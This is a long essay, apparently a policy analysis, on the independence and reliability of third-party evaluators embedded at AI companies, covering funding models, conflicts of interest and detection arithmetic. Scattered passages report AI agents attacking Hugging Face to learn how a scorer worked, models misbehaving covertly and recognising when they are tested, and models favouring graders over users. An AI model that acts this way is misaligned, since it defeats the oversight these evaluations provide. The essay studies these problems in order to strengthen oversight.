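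NPR says the redacted report still raised concern about how close the leading companies are to AI that builds its own successors, and led some people in the field to call for new regulation. But the redactions prevented anyone else from checking METR's reasoning. METR and Anthropic's researchers were quite unsure how to interpret the evidence, so other experts might well have read it differently.

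Legislators have run into the same problem. Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report, and Anthropic declined because publication could help other developers. *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026), a letter of 4 December, asked instead for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne's argument is strong, because a worry about publication does not justify refusing a committee that offers to keep the document private, unless Anthropic thinks the committee would leak it. Anthropic could reasonably ask for a secure reading room. If it refuses altogether, its embedded evaluators will be able to give a national parliament only the same outline they give the public.

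### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 1 October, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (Bot Mutiny, *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing*, 2026). The three were Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. All had been involved in the investigation of the Hugging Face attack (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

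They replied on 8 October in an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees, denying that they had mishandled sensitive information. They wrote that the company's statements about them had made former colleagues afraid to work in ways that had been normal at OpenAI until the week before. AFP's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) reports that they accused the company of firing them for warning about the dangers of AI.

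OpenAI rejected this the next day. It said that the dismissals followed an investigation, that the three had committed a "significant breach of trust", and that the decision had nothing to do with their raising safety concerns. A company is entitled to dismiss people who give away its secrets, including people who work on safety. Whether these three did so depends on what they shared and what permission they had, or reasonably thought they had. Outsiders can't judge that from the two sides' statements.

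The effect on other employees is much the same whoever is right. Less than three weeks before the news broke, Altman had promised evaluators the same access as an employee. An OpenAI engineer who talks to an evaluator now has to guess which remarks count as helping and which could get them fired, so it is safest to say very little.

OpenAI's list of approved employees has one advantage, because people on it know they may talk. But an employee who isn't on the list and thinks their own team is hiding a problem can't raise it privately with Apollo, because Apollo would have to tell OpenAI before discussing it properly. Even after an approved conversation, Apollo can't publish what it heard unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, if an engineer says that a monitor was off for a weekend and the logs show the gap, Apollo can report it. If the logs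 don't show it, OpenAI can decline to confirm it, and Apollo can say only that OpenAI declined and how this limits its conclusions.

Requiring confirmation makes some sense, since employees can be mistaken and a rumour in an official report could do a lot of damage. But the process would be fairer if someone other than OpenAI's management, such as the board's safety committee, decided what to confirm.

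Anthropic's instruction to treat METR's team like colleagues is friendlier, but it encourages employees to speak to evaluators without protecting those who do. In its letter, the Forum asks companies not to retaliate against evaluators, but it doesn't explicitly mention the employees who speak to them either. Either company could easily promise in writing not to discipline anyone for answering an embedded evaluator's questions honestly, and evaluators could reasonably ask for that promise before they next sign.

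## Who should pay for a watchdog and choose its staff?

The evaluators now working inside AI companies are funded in different ways. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture for its embedded work. METR relies mainly on donations and doesn't charge the companies it examines. Apollo Research generally asks for a market-rate fee, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). All of them still depend on their funders, who can influence what they report.

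### How a client gets the report it wants

Competition for clients can make auditors lenient even if nobody offers them a bribe. Suppose ten firms sell audits and a client can choose a different one each year. A firm that reports an embarrassing problem will probably lose that client, and other clients may hear about it and choose a firm known for leniency. Clients who know roughly what the report will say also have no reason to pay for careful measurements, so a lenient firm can skip some of them and charge less than its competitors. After a few years, the careful firms have relaxed their standards or closed.

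*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a remedy for lax pollution auditing in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state had required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by a private firm, which the plant hired and paid. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and the state's pollution board could strike off anyone who filed a false report. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the readings.

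### The Gujarat trial

The researchers worked with the pollution board to study all 473 plants that had to have this kind of audit in two industrial regions. They randomly assigned 233 plants to a new system and left the other 240 under the old one.

Under the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit. Engineering colleges, which never competed to audit these plants, made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how well their readings matched the colleges'. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees an audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

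The researchers also sent the colleges to some plants under the old system to check how honest its audits were. For particles in chimney smoke, auditors had reported 93% of the plants as within the legal limit, but the colleges found 59% above it. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, in a band that held only 19% of the colleges' readings. A plant that passes narrowly attracts less attention than one that passes easily. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant as compliant.

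The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly at the plants under the new one. A corrupt audit market can therefore improve without replacing the auditors.

Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The whole fall came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. This is probably because the board seldom punished small violations severely, so honest audits gave the dirtiest plants the most reason to cut pollution. When its own inspectors found a plant slightly over a limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the electricity less than 10% of the time, compared with more than 70% when a reading was over ten times the limit. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system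 also account for part of the average effect, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the most extreme readings are capped.

The trial tested the reforms together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. The accuracy bonus probably helped, since reported pollution jumped when it began. The reforms also seem to depend on each other. Without repeat checks, auditors can take a higher fee and carry on as before. And if plants can still choose their auditors, those auditors have a reason to stay lenient even if someone occasionally checks their work.

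### What carries over to AI

Payment from a central pool would be easy to adopt for AI, but random assignment would be harder. In the trial's first year, 42 audit firms were available to do a fairly standard job. AI has only a handful of frontier developers and not many more qualified evaluators. The evaluators also specialise, so random assignment might give them work outside their expertise, such as having SecureBio's biologists test a model for scheming.

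More importantly, random assignment meant that a plant could neither choose nor dismiss its auditor. An outside body could give AI developers' evaluators the same protection by appointing them for terms of several years. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's books, and learning how a frontier developer trains its models must take at least as long.

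Repeat checks would work for some questions. A second team could rerun a test on a saved copy of a model, or read the same random sample of agents' transcripts. But a second team can't check a judgement such as "the risk of catastrophe is low" by repeating a measurement. Each extra team also creates another way for a developer's secrets to leak.

The accuracy bonus is the hardest part to copy, because it needs a correct answer to compare with the evaluator's. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative by Rahman, in which whoever hires the inspector secretly changes something and checks whether the inspector reports it. An AI developer's board could have a few staff plant harmless faults in the monitoring logs, or train a copy of a model to have a hidden flaw. This would test whether evaluators can find a problem and whether they will put it in writing.

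One advantage of a small field is that everyone in it will hear about a bad audit, so evaluators have reputations to protect. Duflo and colleagues accept that concentrated markets give auditors better incentives, but they think American experience shows that reputation isn't enough without oversight.

The biggest difference between Gujarat's plants and AI companies is that the plants were legally required to have an audit, and a regulator with real powers read the results. An AI company that receives a critical report mainly risks its reputation. If AI companies behave like those plants, honest reports will change their conduct most where somebody can penalize them for bad results.

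### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Arthur Andersen was one of the world's largest accounting firms and had an excellent reputation to protect. But it was also earning millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing Enron's accounts. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) recounts that when signs of fraud appeared, Andersen ignored them rather than upset a valuable client. Enron's collapse wiped out thousands of jobs and pensions.

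Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which put auditors of listed companies under a private non-profit body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The board decides who may audit these companies, investigates auditors and can fine them. The Act also restricted the other services that auditors can sell to the companies they audit. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission wanted to force companies to change auditors periodically, but that proposal failed.

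American companies therefore still choose and pay their own auditors, and a watchdog oversees the auditors to limit the damage. AI evaluators could immediately adopt the ban on side business with the companies they inspect. A consulting firm that inspects a developer in March and bids in April for a contract to install the developer's products has roughly the same conflict of interest as Andersen, however carefully its inspectors work.

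### Five sources of money

| Source | Independence from developers | Stability | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer fees | Weak; the client can go elsewhere | Lasts while the client is content | Ample |
| Philanthropy | Good, unless donors own shares in developers | Depends on donors' continued interest | Tens of millions of dollars |
| Pooled industry fund | Fairly good, if developers don't control the fund | Moderate; members can leave | Ample |
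| Public levy | Good, though the watchdog then depends on the state | High once a law exists | Ample |
| Insurers | Good, for losses the insurer would have to pay | Good if the law requires insurance | Ample for ordinary accidents, poor for catastrophes |

Direct fees make an evaluator financially dependent on the developers it evaluates. Suppose an evaluator places six people inside a developer with annual revenue of $500 million, and each person costs $500,000 a year, including overheads. The team costs $3 million a year, or 0.6% of the developer's revenue. If the evaluator has four such contracts and no other income, each client provides a quarter of its budget. The developer would hardly notice the fee, but the evaluator would have to lay people off if it lost the contract. Raising the fee would increase the evaluator's dependence.

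Apollo argues for fees because evaluators deserve fair pay and evaluation should come to resemble larger, established industries. It refuses any payment that depends on its findings, and it takes no grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. These rules address the most obvious conflicts of interest, but they don't remove an evaluator's wish to be hired again, which was the main problem in Gujarat. Several American proposals for licensed private verifiers would nevertheless let developers choose and pay the verifiers, which LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* calls a key design flaw.

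An evaluator can also draw on several sources of money, so that losing any one funder does little damage. Epoch AI's *Our funding* describes a research group funded mostly by grants and donations that also has contracts with AI companies such as Google and with government agencies. Readers still need to know who paid for each project, because a group's varied income is little evidence that a study funded by one company is independent.

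Philanthropy has been a larger source of funding than many people expected. In July 2025, Koivula and Tlaie called it unpredictable and insufficient. A year later, METR announced in its *Updates* that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. At the example's prices, that would pay for six-person teams at five developers for more than four years, although METR has other work to fund. Philanthropy still seems unpredictable, because foundations change their priorities and donors can lose interest or money.

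METR's donors include the Audacious Project, Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. It also gets some public money from Britain's AI Security Institute and through a small contract with the European AI Office. Having many donors helps protect METR from pressure by any one of them, but the protection is weaker if many of them have similar interests.

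Koivula and Tlaie want frontier developers to pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. This is the closest equivalent to Gujarat's pool. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate that this contribution would be roughly $10 million to $50 million for the leading companies. Even $10 million would pay for three of the teams in the example. An independent non-profit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society, and the Frontier Model Forum could provide the initial money. Assessors could report interference through a protected channel, and companies that retaliated would face penalties.

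The formula favours developers that rent computing power, because they have much less capital spending than those that build data centres. A charge based on computing costs would be fairer. More seriously, a company that dislikes its assessor could stop contributing. If the contributors gained control of the fund, they could also favour lenient assessors together, as each plant in Gujarat did alone. Koivula and Tlaie would also rotate assessors after a set period, as Britain requires for listed companies. Rotation prevents assessors from becoming too close to the developers they assess, but there are so few AI evaluators that a developer might soon return to its first one.

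A public levy would make the contributions compulsory, so no developer could withdraw its money after a bad report. America's accounting board already raises most of its budget through a fee on listed companies and brokers. But the watchdog might then be afraid of upsetting the government, since a minister who relies on a company's models, or has praised its safety record, may not welcome a damning report about it. Setting the rate in law for several years at a time and keeping ministers out of individual appointments would reduce this risk. A levy also needs legislation, so it can't fund any work this winter.

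Insurance has a good precedent in the inspection of steam boilers. In 1865 a boiler exploded at a German brewery, killing one person. More than 20 entrepreneurs then founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, which grew into the inspection organisations known as TÜV. LawAI would require AI developers to buy liability insurance, so that insurers risk their own money on their assessments. An insurer that overlooks a danger has to pay for the damage, which gives it a stronger reason to be accurate than any of the other four sources provides.

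However, an insurer has a strong reason to prevent harm only up to the limit of its policy. Suppose a developer's AI has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in harm, and its insurer covers at most $1 billion. The expected harm to the world is $1 billion a year, but the insurer's expected loss is only $1 million. The insurer therefore wouldn't pay more than about $1 million a year to eliminate the danger, a third of the price of the six evaluators. It would also have little reason to publish what it found. Koivula and Tlaie acknowledge that AI's potential for worldwide harm makes it difficult to insure, and that insurance would need strong liability laws. Insurers could probably do useful work on data breaches and faulty software, while somebody else paid for inspections aimed at catastrophes.

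Of the five, a pool funded by a levy looks best for routine inspections. A voluntary pool would be a reasonable start. Donations would still be valuable for inquiries that neither the industry nor the government wants.

### Dependence without fees

METR's experience shows that an examiner can depend on a company's goodwill even if it refuses the company's money. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR acknowledges that its work relies on strong relationships with companies and that this affected the exercise. METR let each company drop out without a public announcement at any point before the company approved the use of its private information. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

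METR stands by its conclusions, and some of these choices were probably necessary to get four rival companies to take part. But because a company could leave without this being disclosed, one that expected unfavorable findings could have avoided appearing in the report. One reader commented below the report that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation".

METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists three evaluations done without company involvement, all of models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. METR didn't need to stay on good terms with those developers, but it also learned nothing about how they used their models internally. In Gujarat, a plant had to admit its assigned auditor whether or not they got along. If a central pool funded METR, it would no longer need to raise money, but it would still have to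 stay on good terms with Anthropic until it had a similar right of entry.

Free computing is a smaller form of dependence. METR accepts free tokens, the units in which developers sell the use of their models, and uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Gyges points out that tokens are the developers' main product, so an organisation that accepts millions of dollars' worth is hardly independent. An evaluator shouldn't have to buy the product it is inspecting, but it could accept free tokens only for evaluations and pay for the rest. METR has $71 million in commitments, so it could presumably afford to do this.

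### A small world

METR had only about 35 employees in September, according to Gyges. It needs people who understand how frontier models are trained, and most of them either work for a frontier developer or could, so METR has to compete directly with the developers for staff, as elizabethbarnes explains in a forum post on its behalf. People who move between METR and the developers bring useful knowledge, but they also have friends at their former employer and sometimes own shares in a developer.

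Family ties can also create conflicts of interest. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety specialist who has joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. A METR spokesperson said that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. That is a fair answer about the August report if talks about the appointment also began after the investigation, but it doesn't cover later work. METR is now examining an OpenAI training run, and the investigator should have no part in the conclusions of that work while Christiano is on the board.

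According to Gyges, METR also has financial and personal ties to Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who imagined the IAIA in 2022, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. The grant-maker he used to lead, since renamed Coefficient Giving, gets most of its money from people who have invested in Anthropic. It funded the organisation from which METR separated in 2023. METR appears to have mostly cut that tie, but it recently received $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects that everyone expected the money to reach METR, but admits to having no proof.

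*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) extends the criticism to most of the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve members. Billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move freely among the companies, charities and evaluators. Bak-Coleman compares this to a charity tied to investors in BP and Shell paying for those companies' inspectors. Most people would be suspicious of that arrangement, with good reason.

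Much of the charitable money comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has spent heavily on preventing an AI catastrophe. Some critics conclude from this that the evaluators are too friendly with the companies. Others conclude that they exaggerate the danger, and Bak-Coleman dismisses predictions that AI will soon destroy humanity as "crank claims". An evaluator that takes a company's grandest claims about its own technology too seriously could have both faults, though they would bias its report in opposite directions.

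The more plausible danger is that a shared outlook narrows the questions evaluators ask. METR's mission concerns catastrophes, and people who joined to prevent one may be less interested in whether a chatbot harms a lonely teenager. Some members do study other kinds of harm. Transluce has published a study of how models behave in conversations about mental health, and Bak-Coleman names the Center for Democracy and Technology as an exception to the funding pattern.

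Shared donors and friends don't show that any particular report is biased. Researchers could prove bias in Gujarat because somebody measured the same chimneys again, but nobody has rechecked METR's reports in a similar way.

### METR's reply

METR says on its website that it has accepted no funding from AI companies and can't take donations that employees of frontier developers make or direct. It promises to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the rest in its reports. Under its conflict policy, which Bak-Coleman quotes, staff list every potential conflict and consider whether a reasonable outsider who read the list would trust the assessment materially less.

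Few evaluators have stricter rules about money than METR. But its donation rule covers developers' employees and doesn't mention their shareholders, so it leaves out the donors who worry Gyges and Bak-Coleman most. METR could fix this by publishing its large donors' known stakes in AI companies. METR also decides for itself what a reasonable outsider would think, and a group of close colleagues may not be good at guessing that. Gyges suggests hiring an accounting firm to review METR's conflicts publicly, which would be cheap and much more convincing than METR's own judgment.

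Gyges also accuses METR of letting Amodei's comparison with bank examiners stand. METR had described its role modestly in an earlier statement, quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, which called its work with companies informal pilots and said that it did not yet have formal arrangements as a third-party evaluator. The six desks at Anthropic give METR a good reason to update that statement.

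### Which remedies would help

Disclosure is the easiest remedy, and the Forum's own standard could handle it better. The AEF-1 checklist includes a question about whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work" for the developer or its direct competitors. Bak-Coleman (2026) points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that this misses people who recently left such a company or hope to join one soon. A former OpenAI employee worked on METR's spring report, which covered OpenAI, but did not appear in the report's checklist. During METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic. METR disclosed this to its readers, and its disclosures are Bak-Coleman's source, but the correct answer to the checklist's question was still "no".

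The scientific journal *PNAS* treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. AEF-1 could adopt a similar period and add a question about pending job offers, which would take about two lines.

Ownership by a competitor is also a concern. AEF-1 bars a company from controlling its own evaluator, but it doesn't expressly bar a rival from doing so. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now works inside OpenAI. Bak-Coleman notes that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it. The Forum asked for a better rule in its September letter: no frontier developer should own or govern an evaluator.

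Recusal, which means keeping a conflicted person off a project, goes further than disclosure. Apollo recuses anyone with a financial interest in the organisation it is evaluating. Shares in a competitor should count too, since they give an evaluator a reason to be harsh. Former employees often can't sell their shares for some time, as Koivula and Tlaie note, so a strict rule would exclude some people who know best where to look. American heart specialists have a useful compromise for writing medical guidelines. A panel member with ties to a company whose product competes with one under discussion can join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations. Similarly, a former OpenAI engineer could help METR read OpenAI's training records and leave the conclusions to others.

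Cooling-off periods, which make people wait before moving between an evaluation organization and a developer, are most useful for people leaving the evaluation organization. A former Anthropic employee may be fond of the company or resent it, but someone who hopes to be hired there next month has a clear reason to be lenient. Evaluation organizations could forbid job talks during an assessment and for six months afterwards, but they would have to pay people to wait. If two of the six evaluators in the earlier example left each year and each received six months' pay at the same rate, the annual cost would rise from $3 million to $3.5 million. That is a small price for removing the most obvious temptation in the job. Banning people from evaluating any recent employer for four years would have a much bigger drawback, because their inside knowledge would be badly out of date by the time they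 could use it.

Whoever controls the money should choose the evaluating organisation, and that organisation should choose its own staff. A developer should be able to object to a particular person, since it may have a real security concern. But it should have to explain its objection to someone outside its management, and the evaluator should be free to report the objection. Otherwise, a developer could accept METR as its evaluator but reject a METR employee whose scrutiny it wanted to avoid.

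Using several evaluators helps only if their work overlaps. OpenAI's four evaluators have different jobs, so none of them is likely to notice another's mistake. The colleges in Gujarat were effective because they measured the same pollutants at the same outlets and had no hope of winning the plants' business. University departments or national laboratories could do the same for AI by repeating a random share of the evaluators' tests, and some of them should come from outside the circle of effective altruist donors. A consulting firm would bring a different outlook but would often have other business with the developers. Elon Musk suggested in September that American and Chinese developers could review each other's models. They would be unlikely to go easy on each other, but either side might refuse to give the other access.

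## How much is a watchdog's endorsement worth?

Secure funding and well-chosen staff can make a watchdog willing to report problems, but it must also be able to find them. The value of its endorsement is limited by its ability to detect problems, as simple arithmetic shows.

Suppose 20% of models are unsafe, and a watchdog endorses every model it doesn't fault. It faults 60% of the unsafe models and 10% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, 200 are unsafe, and the watchdog faults 120 of those and endorses the other 80. It also endorses 720 of the 800 safe models. So 80 of its 800 endorsements go to unsafe models, which means an endorsed model has a 10% chance of being unsafe.

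A more lenient watchdog might catch 20% of the unsafe models and wrongly fault only 2% of the safe ones. It would endorse 160 unsafe models and 784 safe ones, so about 17% of its 944 endorsements would go to unsafe models.

In general, let u be the share of models that are unsafe, d the share of unsafe models the watchdog catches, and f the share of safe models it wrongly faults. Then:

chance that an endorsed model is unsafe = u(1 − d) / [u(1 − d) + (1 − u)(1 − f)]

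The chance that an endorsed model is unsafe equals the share of all models that are both unsafe and endorsed, divided by the share that are endorsed. That is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.72), or 10%, for the stricter watchdog and 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.784), or about 17%, for the lenient one.

A buyer who knew nothing about a model already faced a 20% risk that it was unsafe, so the lenient watchdog's endorsement is nearly worthless. Its criticisms, however, are more reliable than the stricter watchdog's. Of the 56 models it faults, 40 are unsafe (71%), compared with 120 of the 200 that the stricter watchdog faults (60%). A watchdog can therefore build a reputation for never making wild accusations even though its endorsements provide very little information.

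To get the risk down to 1% with the same rate of false alarms, the stricter watchdog would have to catch about 96% of unsafe models. A second watchdog of the same quality would help a lot if the two made unrelated mistakes. Together they would catch 84% of unsafe models, and a model that both endorsed would have just under a 5% chance of being unsafe. If they miss the same models, the second endorsement adds nothing.

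Nobody knows the real figures for AI, because there is no set of frontier models already sorted into safe and unsafe on which to test a watchdog's methods. Planting faults for evaluators to find would give a rough estimate of d, but only for the kinds of fault people think to plant.

### Tests that measure something else

Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends reading a safety evaluation like any other experiment, by asking what it measured and what claims the measurement supports. For example, a Western blot measures how much of a protein cells contain. If cells that received a drug contain less of the protein, that doesn't establish that the drug stops cells from making it, because they could also be destroying it faster.

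AI tests leave similar gaps. A test may measure how a model handles single requests, when people want to know whether it can withstand a persistent attacker. Suppose a model refuses 98% of a set of dangerous requests. An attacker can ask for the same thing in hundreds of different ways. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of working, an attacker who made 200 attempts would have about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, so the true figure could be much lower.

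*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from the Canadian government department ISED, separates two ways a test can go wrong. A test lacks construct validity if its score doesn't measure what it claims to measure, and external validity if the test conditions don't resemble real use. A multiple-choice virology quiz could fail in both ways as a test of whether a model helps people build weapons, because it measures recall instead of practical help and terrorists wouldn't use the model to answer multiple-choice questions.

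Even a valid test gives an uncertain result. In the Canadian guide's example, a model gets 83 out of 100 questions right. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of scores to expect on other sets of similar questions, runs from 74% to 89%. A second model that scores 87% may be no better. Each model would need to answer about 600 questions for a four-point gap to be statistically significant. Developers often call a new model safer than the last, but Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that this means the new model scored better on a set of tests that somebody built.

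Scores can also rise without the model getting safer. Even if none of the questions leak into a model's training data, developers may adjust the model until it does well on the test. *AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser et al., 2026) connects this to Goodhart's law, the idea that people who aim at a measure tend to lose sight of what it was supposed to track. Keeping the questions private doesn't prevent such adjustments if the developer can guess what sort of questions the evaluator asks.

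AI agents make evaluation harder. Many older tests asked the model a question and graded its answer, as OpenAI notes in its advice on outside evaluations, but current models use tools and work through long tasks. *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* (Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that found many existing practices poorly suited to such systems. In the attack on Hugging Face, an examiner could not have learned much from any single command about why hundreds of agents were cooperating.

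Stein-Perlman reviewed companies' own reports in 2025 and concluded that *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. The usual fault is to treat a failure to find a dangerous ability as proof that the model lacks it. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) called it extremely likely that evaluations at the time would overlook important threats or fail to bring out everything a model could do. Evaluators have better methods now, but they still can't establish a firm upper limit on a model's abilities.

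### Models that recognise a test

A watchdog could fix its questions and its statistics and still get the wrong answer if the model behaves well only when it is being tested. Removing o3's speculation about tests nearly doubled its rate of covert misbehaviour, but an evaluator who ran the test fifty times would almost certainly have seen misbehaviour at either rate. More testing can reveal misbehaviour that a model's awareness of being tested only makes less frequent, but more testing of the same kind won't help if the model recognises every test and behaves perfectly.

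No published result shows a model doing that, but some recent evidence is worrying. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that in August 2026 Transluce tested whether models behave differently depending on who they think is asking, changing only the user's identity and keeping the tasks the same. The effects were small on average, but with people who appeared to work at AI companies, the models tended to answer more cautiously and reason longer and more critically. Older models sometimes mentioned in their reasoning that they recognised the person. Newer ones don't, according to Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, so evaluators have lost the easiest way to notice when a model recognises someone.

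Training may make this worse. Apollo Research says its work with OpenAI showed that as reinforcement learning goes on, models can increasingly favour what a grader seems to want over what the user asked for. Such a model could mislead an evaluator without any secret plan, simply because it learned in training that its work is usually graded.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. This limitation is especially serious for a watchdog because evaluators share it. A model that recognizes when it is being tested could fool two teams even if their tests differ, so the second endorsement would add much less than the arithmetic above suggests.

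Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample the model's behavior when nothing indicates that it is being watched. Records of ordinary use would provide such samples. Steinhardt objects that this sampling doesn't let evaluators anticipate new problems. Both are right, and a watchdog could use the records to check whether its tests are realistic. If a model cheats in 5% of real coding jobs but only 1% of test jobs, the evaluator should distrust the test.

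### Old methods and short deadlines

A watchdog's detection rate also falls if its methods don't improve as AI systems do. Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, describes a widening gap between what AI systems can do and anyone's capacity to check them. Taylor, who runs an AI company and earlier set up the US government's testing centre, contrasts the summer's hacking incidents with an AI system's new mathematical results, which came with proofs that others could check. An endorsement of a proof is unusually trustworthy because a working checker catches practically every error and the proof doesn't change afterwards, but safety evaluators have no equivalent.

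Evaluators also have to examine something that keeps changing. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out that the same input can produce different outputs by chance or after a change of settings, and that a system which passed last month may behave differently today. Evaluators also have to build a new test when every leading model scores close to 100% on the old one, because it can no longer distinguish between the models.

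Short deadlines make each of these problems worse. An evaluator with a week can run an existing test and report the score. It takes longer to check that the test measures the right thing, repeat it enough times to narrow the uncertainty, and look for signs that the model recognised it as a test, and a hurried team will drop these steps first. The report may look almost the same without them, so a watchdog has good reason to publish how long it had.

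The worth of a watchdog's endorsement also depends on its staff's expertise. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a specialist for every role on the development team, because nobody can audit a role they don't understand. That seems too strict, since auditors of other complicated businesses manage by checking samples and getting outside advice. But if nobody on the audit team has trained a large model with reinforcement learning, the team probably won't notice a subtle mistake in how the developer rewards its model.

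### Stating a claim that could turn out false

*Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) proposes that the developer state a safety claim and that embedded evaluators try to verify or refute it, then report the outcome publicly. This is attractive because a company that commits to a claim in advance can fail the evaluation. If evaluators simply look around and list interesting observations, the company can call almost any list a success.

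Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out the four claims about subversion that Apollo is now examining at OpenAI, and says a developer must be able to make all of them confidently to continue safely. The claims differ in how an evaluator could refute them. A single clear example would refute "Subversion was never attempted during internal deployment." But "The model does not have a propensity for subversion" is a judgement about tests, so people can disagree about how many bad results would refute it.

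The claims also depend on one another. If the fourth claim, that monitors would detect subversive reasoning, is false, then finding no attempts in the company's records is weak evidence that there were none, because the records might contain many attempts that nobody can read. An evaluator should therefore test the fourth claim before giving much credit to the third. The second claim is subject to every problem with tests described above.

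Anthropic already writes its risk reports as numbered claims, and these show how hard it is to draft testable ones. One claim is that models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", and another is that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. An evaluator can judge whether the arguments for such claims are convincing, but no particular observation would refute "unlikely" or "low". The August report supports the claims with narrower statements and a good deal of evidence, which an outsider could check one at a time.

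Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack for METR, thinks it is too early to talk about verifying companies' claims. In a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that the claims are too general and imprecise to verify or disprove, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions about losing control of AI. She thinks evaluators should instead work like scientists, who think of hypotheses that bear on the risk, find creative ways to test them, and publish as much of the evidence as they can.

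Cotra gives several reasons to publish the evidence as well as the conclusion. Competitors mostly learn about one another's safety methods from public documents, which are usually too vague for them to copy the methods. Scientists outside the industry, who would suffer from a catastrophe but gain less from rapid AI development, could join the argument about standards. Readers could also judge whether METR's investigation was thorough or lenient, which they couldn't do if it published only its conclusion.

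Cotra is right about the state of the claims, but open-ended investigation and checking specific claims fit together better than the essay suggests. An open-ended investigation is the best way to discover a problem nobody had thought of, such as agents attacking a company to learn how a scorer worked. It's a poor basis for an endorsement, because nobody has agreed what would count as the company failing. Once investigators know what to look for, the developer can make a precise claim about it, and somebody can recheck that claim every few months.

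*In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (Brookings, 2026) discusses how to ensure that the access companies promised in September produces useful results. Access produces evidence when an evaluator uses it to answer a question that could have had an unwelcome answer. The news that a METR team has employee-like access at Anthropic shouldn't by itself change anyone's estimate of how many unsafe models the team would catch, but a report on what the team looked for, how it looked, and what it found could change that estimate a lot.

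Too much access can even hinder an audit. Chiodo says that giving an auditor a million documents has the same effect as giving them nothing, because either way they can't get anything done. He wants auditors to talk to people instead. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack faced a milder version of the same overload when they had to rely on AI readers to get through the transcripts.

### The case that evaluation helps the developers

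Some people who worry about AI catastrophe think evaluators are making it more likely. Gabriel Alfour, a co-founder of the Torchbearer Community, argued this in *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad*. Torchbearer Community's *Evaluating AI capabilities* summarises his argument that even a perfectly trustworthy warning matters only if someone has to act on it, and that no meaningful rule yet halts or constrains a model because of a bad evaluation. Evaluators also depend on companies for access, and the companies get to describe themselves as independently tested.

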